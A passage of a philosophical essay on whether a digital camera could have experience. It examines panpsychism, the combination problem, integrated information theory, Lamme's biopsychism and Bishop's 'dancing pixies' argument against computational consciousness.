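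Chalmers himself raises a further problem, which is that how much information a device realizes depends on which effects one counts. A photodiode may hold tens of thousands of electrons. A typical converter sorts that charge into 2¹⁴ = 16,384 levels, the compressed picture keeps 256 levels for each colour, and the exposure control may respond to only three conditions. It is unclear whether this gives the camera four sets of experiences or one. Chalmers notes that the same reasoning would put several subjects much like him in his own head, each with slightly different experiences, and he finds that harder to accept than a conscious thermostat. He therefore suspects that some restriction is needed. Perhaps only amplified information counts, meaning information that makes a large difference later in the process, and perhaps the degree of amplification sets the intensity of the experience. Read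 literally, this would mean that turning up a camera's sensitivity made its experience more intense in the same light. Chalmers does not settle on this or any other restriction, so his account leaves open what a camera experiences and how many experiences occur in it.

### Particles, individuals and collections

Chalmers's 2013 paper defines panpsychism in terms of fundamental physical entities, without reference to information processing. One version he discusses goes back to Bertrand Russell. We know from physics what mass does (it resists acceleration and attracts other masses) but not what mass is in itself. Russellian panpsychists propose that the property that does these things is experiential. Chalmers expects a quark's experience to be much simpler than an experience of red.

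None of this depends on lenses or sensors, because an electron in a camera has the same mass and charge as an electron in a brick, so presumably it has the same kind of experience, if any. The philosopher Galen Strawson has a different argument for panpsychism, which Turausky sets out. Liquid water can consist of molecules that are not liquid, and we can see why the water flows once we know how the molecules move. Strawson argues that nothing comparable could explain why wholly non-experiential stuff should yield experience, so there must have been experience in the ingredients all along. This argument is about ingredients, and it doesn't establish which larger things have an experience of their own. One of Strawson's examples of unproblematic emergence is a cricket team, which consists of eleven things that are not cricket teams, and nobody thinks the team has a mind in addition to those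 of its players.

The tradition begun by the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead has the most to say about which wholes have experience. Whitehead held in *Process and Reality* (1929) that the world consists of momentary events, each with some degree of feeling. His follower Charles Hartshorne distinguished a compound individual, such as an animal, from an aggregate, such as a rock. Only the individual has feelings of its own in addition to those of its parts. Hartshorne thought that a plant's cells might feel even though the plant did not, and liked to quote Whitehead's remark that a tree is a democracy. David Ray Griffin, who named this position panexperientialism, explained that the "pan" refers to all genuine individuals, not all things.

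To distinguish aggregates from things with experience of their own, these philosophers ask whether the whole acts as a unit in a way that its parts don't explain. A camera seems to fail this test. Light frees electrons, an amplifier responds to their charge, and a converter responds to the amplifier. We can explain each step without referring to the camera as a whole. On this view, the camera is an aggregate and has no experience of its own, even if its atoms do.

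But most scientists would say that a human body's movements also follow from what its parts do. If so, the same test makes a person an aggregate. Griffin avoided this by holding that a person's mind influences her cells, which commits him to gaps in the physical explanation of the body. Chalmers says most physicists would reject this position, which is a large bet on the future of physics. Griffin could therefore exclude the camera, but his reason is at least as controversial as panpsychism.

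### A million parts and one viewer

Panpsychists who believe that particles have experience have to explain how many small experiences could make up one larger experience. This is called the combination problem, and Chalmers describes it as the best reason he knows for disbelieving panpsychism. William James illustrated the problem in 1890 with twelve men who each think of one word of a twelve-word sentence. However hard they concentrate and however closely they stand together, nobody is thinking of the whole sentence.

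Even if each of the million photodiodes in a camera's sensor experiences the brightness of its own small patch of the image, there may be no experience of a face anywhere in the sensor. If the pupil of an eye falls on one photodiode, that photodiode has a dark experience, while another some way off has a light one. None of them experiences an eye, because an eye is a pattern across a great many photodiodes.

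The processor receives numbers from all the photodiodes, but that doesn't show that it is a single subject that sees. It consists of transistors, and if these have experiences too, they add more small experiences to those of the photodiodes. Panpsychists still have to explain whether exchanging signals joins any of these experiences into one subject.

Panpsychists also have to explain the qualities of experience. Physics describes particles with a short list of properties, such as mass, charge and spin, and it is unclear how the few kinds of experience that go with these could blend into red, lilac and the smell of coffee. The arrangement of experience is also hard to explain. Chalmers observes that our experience seems smooth and unified, whereas a simple sum of what goes on in the particles of a brain ought to be jagged. A sensor faces the same problem even though its photodiodes are arranged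 like the parts of the picture, because a thousand experiences side by side are not an experience of things side by side.

If small experiences combined freely, there would be far too many viewers. A million photodiodes form

2^1,000,000 − 1

different groups, from single photodiodes to the whole sensor, and each group would be a subject: the left half, every third pixel, all the pixels but one. If they never combined, there would be no human viewers either. The panpsychist needs a principle that lets a brain through and keeps most of these groups out, and until she has one she cannot say on which side of the line the camera falls.

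In his 2013 paper, Chalmers distinguishes two approaches. In constitutive panpsychism, small experiences add up to a large one, perhaps together with facts about structure or function. In emergent panpsychism, they do not add up, and a further law of nature may specify when a large experience arises from small ones. Such a law could include or exclude cameras. Chalmers prefers constitutive panpsychism because he thinks the emergent kind inherits many of the problems of dualism, the view that experience is something over and above the physical world. In 1996 he had suggested that small experiences might combine according to the information they jointly carry rather than their positions in space. Since the photodiodes in an ideal sensor have no effect on one another, this suggestion gives little reason to expect a viewer in the sensor. The processor is a better candidate, but a viewer there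 would still need to have visual experience for the camera to see.

### Experience that is not sight

Even a camera with a single, unified experience might see nothing. Lamme's panpsychist says that the camera could see but be unable to tell us, which is a claim that goes well beyond panpsychism.

Chalmers suggests that a compact-disc player's experience, if it has one, would probably be nothing more than a "flat" structure of bits. It need not be an experience of music, even if the player holds a symphony. A camera also stores a picture as a string of bits. Sending those bits to a loudspeaker would produce a hiss, and nothing in the camera's memory makes them represent colours rather than sounds.

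It is also unclear what would determine the spatial arrangement of a camera's experience. Suppose a manufacturer scrambled the addresses at which a camera stores its pixels and changed every program that reads them to match. The camera would produce the same photographs and draw the same frames around faces, but the numbers for the left eye and the right eye would be scattered across the chip. If the camera's experience depended on where things happen in the chip, the face in it would be scrambled too, although nobody could tell from the pictures. If it depended on how the programs use the numbers, the experience would keep its arrangement. In that case, only the relations between pixels that the camera uses could shape the experience. A camera that finds faces uses some of these relations, while one that only stores its pictures uses hardly any.

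To count as an experience of the scene, a camera's experience would have to do more than change when the scene does. Similar scenes would have to produce similar experiences, things next to each other in the scene would have to appear next to each other, and all this would have to belong to one subject. Chalmers proposes that in human beings, the structure of experience mirrors the structure of the information available for controlling behaviour. If this principle also applied to a camera, the camera could experience roughly what it acts on, such as the overall brightness or the position of a face, which is much less than the photograph contains.

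Panpsychists may even have a reason to expect a mismatch between experience and behaviour. In *Harmony in a panpsychist world*, Saad (2022) notes that our experiences suit what we do next. For example, pain makes it reasonable to pull away, and we usually do. Saad thinks that this fit needs an explanation, and that panpsychism makes it less puzzling. A winning lottery ticket is remarkable if it was the only one sold, but much less so if millions of others lost. Likewise, if experience exists all over the physical world and most of it does not fit the behaviour of the things that have it, it is less surprising that ours does.

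Saad's argument is about how widespread experience is, and it leaves open whether cameras have it. But a panpsychist who accepts the argument should not expect a camera's experience to match its pictures. While the camera draws a frame around a smiling face, it might feel something like a faint itch, or something we have no word for. A panpsychist who says that the camera sees is assuming that its experience and pictures do match. According to Saad, panpsychists gain nothing by assuming such a match in non-biological things, because it would be one more coincidence to explain.

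### Arvan and Maley on digital machines

The philosophers Arvan and Maley argue in *Panpsychism and AI Consciousness* that if panpsychism is true, digital machines may be incapable of coherent experience. Their argument assumes constitutive panpsychism about particles and focuses on AI systems, but it may also apply to cameras, since their processors are digital too.

They use the words "analogue" and "digital" in a special sense. An analogue device represents a quantity by a physical magnitude that rises and falls with it, as a column of mercury gets taller when the temperature rises. A digital device represents it by a string of digits. The number 436 is 110110100 in binary, and a computer may store it as a row of circuit elements at either five volts or zero. When the number changes, the digits change, but no single voltage rises and falls with it. An analogue device can change in steps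 as well as smoothly. A fuel gauge that shows the level with a row of bars is analogue because less fuel means fewer bars.

Arvan and Maley note that when a sound gets louder, neurons in the ear fire faster and the sound we experience becomes more intense. They argue that if panpsychism is true, our experience consists of tiny experiences that accompany fundamental physical magnitudes. To produce a coherent experience, the brain must therefore combine these magnitudes so that they rise and fall with what they represent. A digital machine does not combine them this way. Suppose that five volts accompanied an experience of red and zero volts one of green. A machine that used the string 10101011111 to represent a shade of blue would experience a jumble of red and green instead. Arvan and Maley compare this to the static on an old television set and conclude that a digital machine could have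 a coherent experience only by chance.

They think more voltage levels would not help. A decimal machine would store 828 as eight volts, two volts and eight volts, but the first eight volts would stand for eight hundred and the last for eight, so the same voltage would represent very different amounts.

Only part of a digital camera is digital in this sense. The sensor is analogue, because more light puts more charge in a photodiode. The converter breaks this correspondence by turning the charge into binary numbers. When brightness rises from 127 to 128, the stored bits change from 01111111 to 10000000, so all eight flip, whereas a jump from 0 to 128 flips only one. The number of bits that change therefore bears little relation to the change in brightness. A film camera never makes this conversion, because more light leaves more silver on the negative. But Arvan and Maley also require the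 magnitudes to combine in the right way, and grains of silver hardly affect each other, so being analogue doesn't mean that film sees.

The weakest premise is the one linking neurons to fundamental magnitudes. A firing rate is a number of events per second. When a neuron fires twice as fast, this changes how many particles move, where, and when, but every electron keeps the same charge. If a brain can build a changing experience out of that, it does so through arrangement and timing, and a digital machine has plenty of both. Arvan and Maley admit that nobody knows how the brain combines tiny experiences, and mention some speculative work on quantum effects in living things. But without an account of how the brain combines them, they cannot show that it has to use magnitudes in their analogue sense.

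Chalmers's suggestion about joint information supports the opposite view. If small experiences combine according to the information they carry together, a string of bits might yield a smooth experience of blue. Arvan and Maley could object that the information in a string depends on how someone reads it. This is true of digits on paper, but in a working machine the first 8 in 828 has different effects from the last. An adding circuit's wiring makes it carry from the units to the tens and from the tens to the hundreds, whether or not anyone reads the digits.

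The comparison with television also hides the combination problem. Someone who looks at static on a screen sees all of it at once, as one scene. If nothing joins the tiny experiences in a processor, the argument would imply that the camera contains a great many experiences but no one who sees the static, the same result that already followed from the million photodiodes.

### Where integrated information theory agrees and disagrees

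Because Tononi's theory allows experience in some very simple devices, people often call it a form of panpsychism. Tononi and Koch encourage this up to a point. They write, in a passage quoted by Arvan and Maley, that their theory, in line with the central intuitions of panpsychism, treats consciousness as "an intrinsic, fundamental property of reality". They also think that experience comes in degrees and is common among living things. These views are close to what Chalmers said about the series from mouse to thermostat.

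Chalmers requires only states that make a difference, while Tononi and Koch also require integration, so they disagree about where experience ends. A thermostat whose sensor drives a switch without feedback meets Chalmers's condition but, like a one-way photodiode, has a Φ of zero. Brette had written that Tononi and Koch's theory assigns consciousness to thermostats, and one of his readers raised this objection. Brette replied that a thermostat is not exactly feedforward if one counts its surroundings, because the heater warms the room and the room acts on the sensor. That is true, but the loop then runs through the room, so any integration would belong to the thermostat, heater and air together.

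Their disagreement with constitutive panpsychism is deeper. Constitutive panpsychists believe that a person's experience consists of the experiences of the particles in their brain. Tononi's rule that only the most integrated of several overlapping systems has experience implies that those particles have none. He writes that the larger scale supersedes the smaller, and lists the molecules in his own brain among the things excluded. His theory therefore doesn't have to explain how small experiences combine in a conscious brain. But as Arvan and Maley point out, constitutive panpsychism about particles and IIT cannot both be true.

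Chalmers defines panpsychism as the view that every member of some fundamental type, such as every electron, has experience. IIT does not seem to fit this definition, because it implies that the electrons in a waking person's cortex have no experience of their own. It also implies that if a camera's photodiodes formed a single subject, the individual photodiodes would have no experience. A constitutive panpsychist would say that the photodiodes must have some, because otherwise the camera's experience would have nothing to consist of.

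## What a camera without experience would mean for panpsychism

Lamme's footnote moves from a camera that sees to panpsychism. One can also argue in the opposite direction, from a camera without experience to the falsity of panpsychism:

1. If panpsychism is true, every physical object has experience.
2. A digital camera is a physical object.
3. A digital camera has no experience.
4. Therefore, panpsychism is false.

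The conclusion follows from the premises, and nobody disputes that a camera is a physical object. Universal panpsychists also accept the first premise, which is their own view. A single camera without experience would refute that view, so they have to hold that every camera has experience.

A similar argument works against the view that all information processing comes with experience, which Chalmers explored in 1996. This view implies that a camera has experience even when it only sets its exposure, because that involves processing information. Chalmers considered limiting the view to information that a system amplifies, but this would not exempt the camera, because its pixels amplify the charge of a few thousand electrons into a signal that determines how the picture looks.

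Both arguments work only if the camera has no experience at all. A universal panpsychist can accept that cameras are blind, so Lamme's experiments, which are about vision, do little to challenge her view.

### Two ways for a camera to lack experience

Fundamental panpsychists reject the first premise, since they don't believe that every object has experience of its own. A camera without experience might still trouble them, depending on whether "without experience" means that the camera is not itself a subject or that there is no experience anywhere in it.

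Fundamental panpsychists can accept that the camera as a whole is not a subject. Like Strawson's cricket team, it could be an aggregate with no experience beyond that of its parts.

If there is no experience anywhere in the camera, fundamental panpsychism fails. On Chalmers's definition, panpsychism is the view that every member of some fundamental physical type has experience. A camera contains the same types of electrons and quarks as a brain. If the camera's electrons and quarks have no experience, then no electrons or quarks do, and the panpsychist can't explain a person's experience in terms of the experience of particles in the brain. She could appeal to a type of particle found in brains and not in cameras, but physicists know of none.

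No test of a camera could show that it contains no experience at all. An engineer could cut the power, remove the sensor or grind the device to powder, and the particles would still behave as the laws of physics predict. Russellian panpsychists hold that experience underlies properties such as mass and charge, so an electron with experience would give the same reading on every instrument as an electron without it. To rule out experience anywhere in the camera, one would first have to show that particles have none, and the camera would then add nothing to the case against panpsychism.

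Panpsychists are partly to blame for the confusion. In *A Panpsychist Dead End*, Nagasawa (2021) observes that they tend to be vague about how many large objects have experience. Some seem to think all of them do, and others that only a few do, such as the brains of humans and other sentient animals.

### A rule that includes brains and excludes cameras

A fundamental panpsychist who agrees that a camera is not a subject still believes that a person is one. She needs a rule by which particles form a subject in a brain but not in a camera, although she believes the particles in both have experience.

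The need for a rule weakens one of the attractions of her view. As Nagasawa explains, common sense implies that experience began at a particular time in a small region of the universe, which makes for an uneven picture. Panpsychists can say instead that experience exists throughout space and time. But if brains are the only large subjects, then large subjects also appeared late and in few places. The panpsychist may reply that tables did too, since none existed until somebody put pieces of wood together. We understand how pieces of wood make a table, but nobody understands how the experiences of particles make up a person's experience, which is the combination problem. So nobody can explain why the experiences of a camera's particles don't make up a larger experience too.

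She could treat the rule as an extra law of nature, but she would then lose an advantage of constitutive panpsychism. Nagasawa points out that panpsychism by itself multiplies the hard problem, because we now have to explain the experience of particles as well as that of people. Constitutive panpsychists hope to avoid this. If the experiences of particles make up a person's experience, explaining the former also explains the latter. With an extra law, the person's experience would no longer follow from what the particles experience, so explaining the particles' experience would not be enough.

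It is also hard to say what the law would apply to. According to *Toy Models of Top Down Causation*, brains seem too complex to be the elementary cases of a fundamental law. The paper discusses the option that elementary consciousness belongs to some systems larger than particles but smaller than brains. This may fit physics better, but it makes cameras harder to exclude, because a processor contains many systems of that size.

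Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) offers a rule for which systems are conscious. Since *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* introduced IIT 3.0, the theory has counted every strictly feedforward device as unconscious, however complicated. *Reflections of a Natural Scientist on Panpsychism* credits IIT with solving the combination problem because it provides such a rule.

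But panpsychists can't simply borrow the rule. Mørch (2018), in *Is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness Compatible with Russellian Panpsychism?*, argues that IIT would help Russellian panpsychists with the combination problem if the two views were compatible, but that they aren't as they stand. Under IIT, integration may be highest in a coarse description of a system, which leaves out much of what its smallest parts are doing. Russellian panpsychists want experience to underlie all the physical detail, and Mørch calls this conflict the coarse-graining problem. One of her two solutions is to change IIT's exclusion postulate, the rule that only the most integrated of several overlapping systems has experience.

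Anyone who thinks that people have experience and cameras do not, whether panpsychist or not, has to say what makes the difference. Lamme's recurrent processing is one attempt. The problem for the fundamental panpsychist is that she has attributed experience to every electron and still has to answer the same question.

### What the camera's silence shows

A universal panpsychist has to deny that the camera lacks experience, and Lamme's footnote supplies her reply: perhaps the camera does see, but cannot tell us. To assess it, suppose someone gives a probability of 0.1 to the claim that a certain camera sees. She then notices that it has never reported seeing anything. An ordinary camera has no way to make such a report, so its silence is certain whether or not it sees. By Bayes' theorem, her new probability is

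(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.1.

A panpsychist who began at 0.9 would likewise stay at 0.9.

Compare a woman who is awake, facing a bright lamp, and says that she sees nothing. Suppose we were 90% sure beforehand that she could see it. If a person who saw the lamp would deny it 2% of the time, and a person who did not see it would deny it 98% of the time, the probability that she sees it falls to

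(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16.

Her denial is evidence because people who see a lamp usually say so. We have no such expectation of cameras.

The panpsychist's reply therefore stops anyone from using the camera's silence as evidence against her, but it does not support the claim that the camera sees. The camera would be just as silent if it heard music or were in constant pain and could not tell us.

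The words "cannot tell" also suggest that the camera's experience plays no part in its output, which does not fit Russellian panpsychism. In the comments on Conscience and Consciousness' *Can Panpsychism be Tested and Does It Matter?*, a reader asks Philip Goff how someone's experience of an apple could play any part in her saying that she is conscious of it, when physical events seem to explain her words. Goff answers that the experience is the intrinsic nature of some of those physical events. If the same were true of a camera, its experience would be involved when it printed a name under a face, but the name would still not be evidence of that experience.

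### Evidence for experience that nobody reports

Researchers can sometimes find evidence of an experience without asking for a report. In binocular rivalry, each eye gets a different picture, and people see the two alternately. In a 2014 study, Stefan Frässle and colleagues used patterns that moved in opposite directions. People's eyes involuntarily follow the pattern they see, so the researchers could use eye movements to infer what participants were seeing. They could check these inferences against button presses and then do without the presses. Some of the frontal brain activity that accompanied switches between patterns disappeared when participants no longer had to report them.

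This method initially relies on reports, as Owen's scans of his unresponsive patient did. The eye movements count as evidence because they match what people say when asked. With a camera, researchers could find a signal that always accompanies the detection of a face, but they could not check whether it also accompanies an experience of the face.

Even in people, it is unclear how far this method extends. Wiens doubts that common sense supports the idea that people have experiences they are completely unaware of. He also thinks the evidence that recurrent processing is necessary for experience is stronger than the evidence that it is sufficient. If he is right, finding recurrence would not be enough to show that a person had an unreported experience, let alone that a chip did.

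Any evidence about cameras must therefore come from a theory that researchers have tested in humans and then extended to devices. In Consciousness We Trust's *Open letter to NIH on Neuroethics Roadmap (BRAIN initiative) 2019* (2020) reproduces a letter to the US National Institutes of Health from 46 researchers, including Block, Dehaene, Owen and Seth. They wanted research to concentrate on humans, who can report their experience, before anyone applied the results to simpler animals or more controversial cases. They accepted that there is support for a link between consciousness and complex brain activity in humans, but did not consider it scientifically established, or currently testable, that the link holds for all physical systems. Six years later, Mudrik and colleagues, who include Lamme and Dehaene, described a field that still had not agreed on a theory.

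A made-up example shows how much depends on the extension. Suppose that, leaving theories aside, a woman thinks it 50% likely that a camera has experience. She is 60% confident that recurrent processing separates conscious from unconscious vision in humans. If it does, she thinks there is a 30% chance that nothing anywhere has experience without it. She then gives 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 to a view that excludes a camera without recurrence. If her opinion is otherwise unchanged, her probability that the camera has experience is

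(1 − 0.18) × 0.5 = 0.41.

Even if new experiments made her certain about humans, the result would still be (1 − 0.3) × 0.5 = 0.35. For it to fall much lower, she would have to become more confident that the theory applies to everything, and experiments on humans can do little to justify that.

### Is panpsychism untestable?

Many scientists object to panpsychism because they see no way to test it. *Panpsychism hangs around like an unwanted guest* (Why Evolution Is True, 2020) says that panpsychism has made no progress for this reason, and quotes Anil Seth's complaint that there are no experiments on whether stones are aware. *Reflections of a Natural Scientist on Panpsychism* shares many of the panpsychist's intuitions but finds no research programme in panpsychism that would suggest new experiments. *What is exactly the problem with panpsychism?* (2022) says that the concept of integrated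 information can in principle be applied to a photodiode or a subatomic particle, but that there is no evidence to confirm that either is conscious.

Goff responds to the common objection that we have no evidence of consciousness outside brains. He agrees that nobody has observed consciousness outside a living brain, but adds that nobody has observed it inside one either. A surgeon who looks at a patient's brain does not see the patient's feelings. Failing to find something counts against a theory only if the theory implies that we should have found it, and panpsychism does not imply that we should be able to observe experience in rocks or particles.

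Goff's opponents might answer that we should believe only in what we can observe or what our observations support. Goff replies that on this principle we should not believe in consciousness at all, since from the outside people could just be complicated mechanisms. Yet each of us knows that she is conscious better than she knows anything she has learned by observation. (Goff means observation from the outside, though he did not object when a reader suggested counting introspection as observation too.) He concedes that outside observation alone gives no reason to accept panpsychism. He accepts it because he thinks it best explains how what we observe fits with what we know of our own experience, while materialism and dualism face serious problems.

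Goff is right that failing to observe experience in a camera proves nothing. But his explanatory argument supports fundamental panpsychism much better than it supports the claim that cameras see. If we need experience in particles to explain experience in people, we have a reason to attribute it to a camera's particles too, but the explanation doesn't require the camera itself to see.

Nagasawa thinks that constitutive Russellian panpsychism leads to a "cognitive dead end" because, even if it is true, we cannot know how it might solve the hard problem. If so, it is hard to see how Goff could use the explanatory argument to show that panpsychism explains experience better than its rivals, at least if he defends this version. We would also be unable to work out from the experiences of particles whether a camera is a subject.

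The charge of untestability also applies to the panpsychist's opponents. Love (2026), in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*, asks how anyone would test or confirm the laws that panpsychists need to connect physical states with experiences. But he thinks it is equally impossible to show scientifically that a machine has no experience. He argues that science describes the world from no particular point of view, whereas an experience exists from the point of view of whoever has it. He compares the search for a measure of consciousness with research on pain, where no biological marker can prove or disprove that a person is in pain and the best standard is still the patient's own report, which a camera cannot give.

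Love probably goes too far in calling the whole question a category error. He accepts that we attribute experience to other people by analogy with ourselves, and some analogies are better than others, so some conclusions about other minds have more support than others. Still, he shows why critics can't easily combine the two objections to panpsychism. If no test could show whether a stone is aware, then no test has shown that a camera is not, and the critic needs another basis for the premise that the camera has no experience. She could appeal to simplicity and say we should not attribute experience to anything without a reason. That is sensible advice about what to believe, but it leaves universal panpsychism unsupported rather than refuted.

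### Lamme's treatment of panpsychism in 2018

In *Challenges for theories of consciousness*, Lamme describes a related problem in his own field. He worries that theories designed to explain human experience attribute it to far too many things, and he thinks they do so because they are "fairly simple, too simple maybe". Two neurons are enough for recurrence, as Herzog and colleagues also noted, and a third makes it possible to distinguish local from global recurrence, a difference that matters in Dehaene's theory. A few lines of code can model attention, working memory, report or a system's monitoring of its own states. Versions of these functions exist throughout the animal kingdom and perhaps in plants.

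He concludes that IIT, the workspace theory and his own recurrent processing theory all lead to a limited panpsychism. On this view, all animals and possibly plants are conscious, or at least have some conscious processes and some unconscious ones. He asks whether to accept this result or to add an ingredient that would exclude the simplest beings and devices.

Accepting Lamme's view would give us little reason to think an ordinary camera has experience. The view allows even small circuits to have experience, but only if they contain a loop, and a bare image sensor has none. It is therefore neither universal nor fundamental panpsychism. It could become fundamental panpsychism if we defined "loop" loosely enough to include two electrons, which affect each other by repulsion. To avoid that, Lamme would have to say which mutual influences count as recurrent processing.

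Lamme's experiments cannot test every ingredient a theorist might add to an account of experience. They compare conscious with unconscious vision, so they can reveal only what differs between the two. Suppose that experience also requires living tissue, or a brain above a certain size. Either requirement would exclude a chip, but the comparison could not show that it matters, because the monkey that sees the figure and the monkey that misses it both have living brains of normal size. A theorist who adds such a requirement because it keeps devices out is relying on intuition, not on the experiments.

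### Lamme and Lau on living things

In 2020 Lamme endorsed a condition for experience that excludes all cameras. Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist who defends a higher-order theory, had written on Twitter that scientists don't really take panpsychism seriously, and Lamme challenged him to hold a poll. SelfAwarePatterns' *The issues with biopsychism* (2020) reports that the discussion led to two surveys. The blogger, who is not a scientist, took part in both, so they can't have been a reliable measure of scientific opinion.

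In his own account on his blog, In Consciousness We Trust, Lau writes that he was surprised to learn Lamme was not a panpsychist. Lamme called himself a biopsychist. He thought that only something biological can be conscious, and that most if not all living organisms are. The philosopher Evan Thompson pointed out that the word goes back at least to Ernst Haeckel in 1892. Lau is a functionalist in a broad sense. He thinks that whatever matters for consciousness is something software could in principle do, whether it runs on neurons or chips.

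Lau's first argument against the claim that all living things are conscious is that even simple perception involves complicated computations. These may depend on brain areas such as the prefrontal cortex, which develop late and evolved late, and very simple organisms have nothing similar. Lamme would probably reject this argument, since he denies that experience requires those areas.

Lau's other objection is more troublesome for him. Suppose images of a cat and a monkey compete in binocular rivalry, and a person currently sees the cat. The neurons that represent the monkey are less active but just as alive. If all living things are conscious, Lau argues, these neurons must be conscious too, even though the person is unaware of it. There would then be no unconscious perception, which Lau jokes would please Ian Phillips.

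In his masking experiments, Lamme assumes that any experience in a brain belongs to the one person who can report it. As a biopsychist, he can no longer take this for granted. He could reply that only whole organisms are conscious, and that a neuron is a part of one. But then he needs a rule that explains why an amoeba is conscious and a living cell in a brain is not. A panpsychist needs the same kind of rule to separate brains from cameras.

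A weaker version of biopsychism avoids this problem. In this version, only living things can be conscious, but many are not. Lau attributes it to Ned Block, and SelfAwarePatterns considers it much more common than the stronger version among scientists, especially biologists. Block has since defended the importance of biology at more length. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?*, he argues that computational theories overlook the possibility that consciousness depends on the biological processes that carry out the brain's computations.

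Lau also doubts the weaker version, because biologists look for mechanisms. If consciousness required a certain type of neuron with certain receptors, biologists would next ask what these do, and once we knew, we could presumably build something that did the same. Lau says it would sound like magic if the replacement worked exactly like the original but lacked experience, and he asks how anyone would ever find out.

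In his 2014 talk, for example, Lamme described his work with ketamine, an anaesthetic. The Cognitive Neuroscience Society reports that the drug disrupts pathways using NMDA receptors, which help to integrate visual information and are involved in learning. No camera has NMDA receptors. If they matter because they integrate information and allow the brain to learn, an engineer could try to give a camera the same abilities. If they matter for some other reason, Lamme would have to say what it is.

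Thompson and the philosopher Bryce Huebner persuaded Lau to concede that a mechanism might be so thoroughly biological that any copy of it would have to keep itself alive and run its own metabolism. Such a copy would be more or less a living thing, so on this view a camera could have experience only after engineers had turned it into something very unlike a camera.

Biopsychism gives Lamme a clear answer about the camera, but he then has to say what is special about life. A universal panpsychist doesn't have to do this because, as SelfAwarePatterns remarks in a reply to a reader, if everything is conscious, nobody needs to identify what sets conscious things apart. Lamme's answer also no longer depends on his experiments, because a camera would not be alive however much recurrent processing it had.

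### Bishop's dancing pixies

The computer scientist Mark Bishop uses the absurdity of panpsychism to argue against conscious machines. In *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it* (2020), he claims that no computer understands anything. One of his arguments, "dancing with pixies", is that if computation were enough for experience, every open physical system would have experience. An open system exchanges energy or matter with its surroundings, as a rock does when it warms in the sun.

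Suppose a robot has an experience because of the program it runs. For one minute it receives a fixed input, so the program passes through a fixed series of states, say A, B, A, B. Bishop builds on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who held that an open system is never in exactly the same state twice. In the same minute, a rock therefore passes through four different states, r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. If we label r₁ and r₃ "A", and r₂ and r₄ "B", the rock has gone through A, B, A, B, just as the robot did. If going through those states is enough for the experience, the rock has had it too.

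With suitable labels, one can do the same for any program and any open system. If computation were enough for experience, experiences would therefore be everywhere, like pixies dancing in every rock. Bishop considers this absurd and concludes that computation is not enough.

The pixies would not help a panpsychist defend the claim that a camera sees, even if she welcomed them. With the lens cap on, the camera would still go through a series of states, and under different labellings these would match the states of programs processing images of a face, a tree or an empty street. The camera would have all of these experiences at once, regardless of where it was pointing.

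The standard reply, which Chalmers developed in 1996, is that a program determines not only one series of states but also what would have happened with a different input. If a face detector had received another picture, it would have gone through other states. The labels for the rock match only what happened during that minute and don't specify what the rock would have done otherwise.

Chalmers found that this condition needs strengthening. An object that contains a clock and a dial can satisfy it for any program that takes no input, because we can assign a separate series of states to each position of the dial. He therefore added a requirement for programs whose state consists of many separate values. Each value must correspond to a separate part of the object, and these parts must affect each other as the program specifies. A camera's processor meets this stronger condition for its own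 face detector, but an ordinary rock does not.

Bishop answered Chalmers in 2002 with a thought experiment in which a robot runs a complete program on a fixed input, and an engineer deletes, one at a time, the instructions that this run never uses. The robot still goes through the same states, but at the end only a fixed series of states is left, which is all the rock had. If the robot had an experience at the start and none at the end, it lost the experience because the engineer removed instructions it never used.

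Chalmers can reply that the deletions change how the robot's parts would affect each other, even if they don't change what happens during the run. The central question in the dispute is whether that can affect experience. Tononi would accept that it can, since he thinks a grid of inactive gates may be conscious. The idea is still surprising, because it implies that if computation were enough to give a camera experience, deleting its smile-recognition routine might change what it experienced while it photographed an empty wall.
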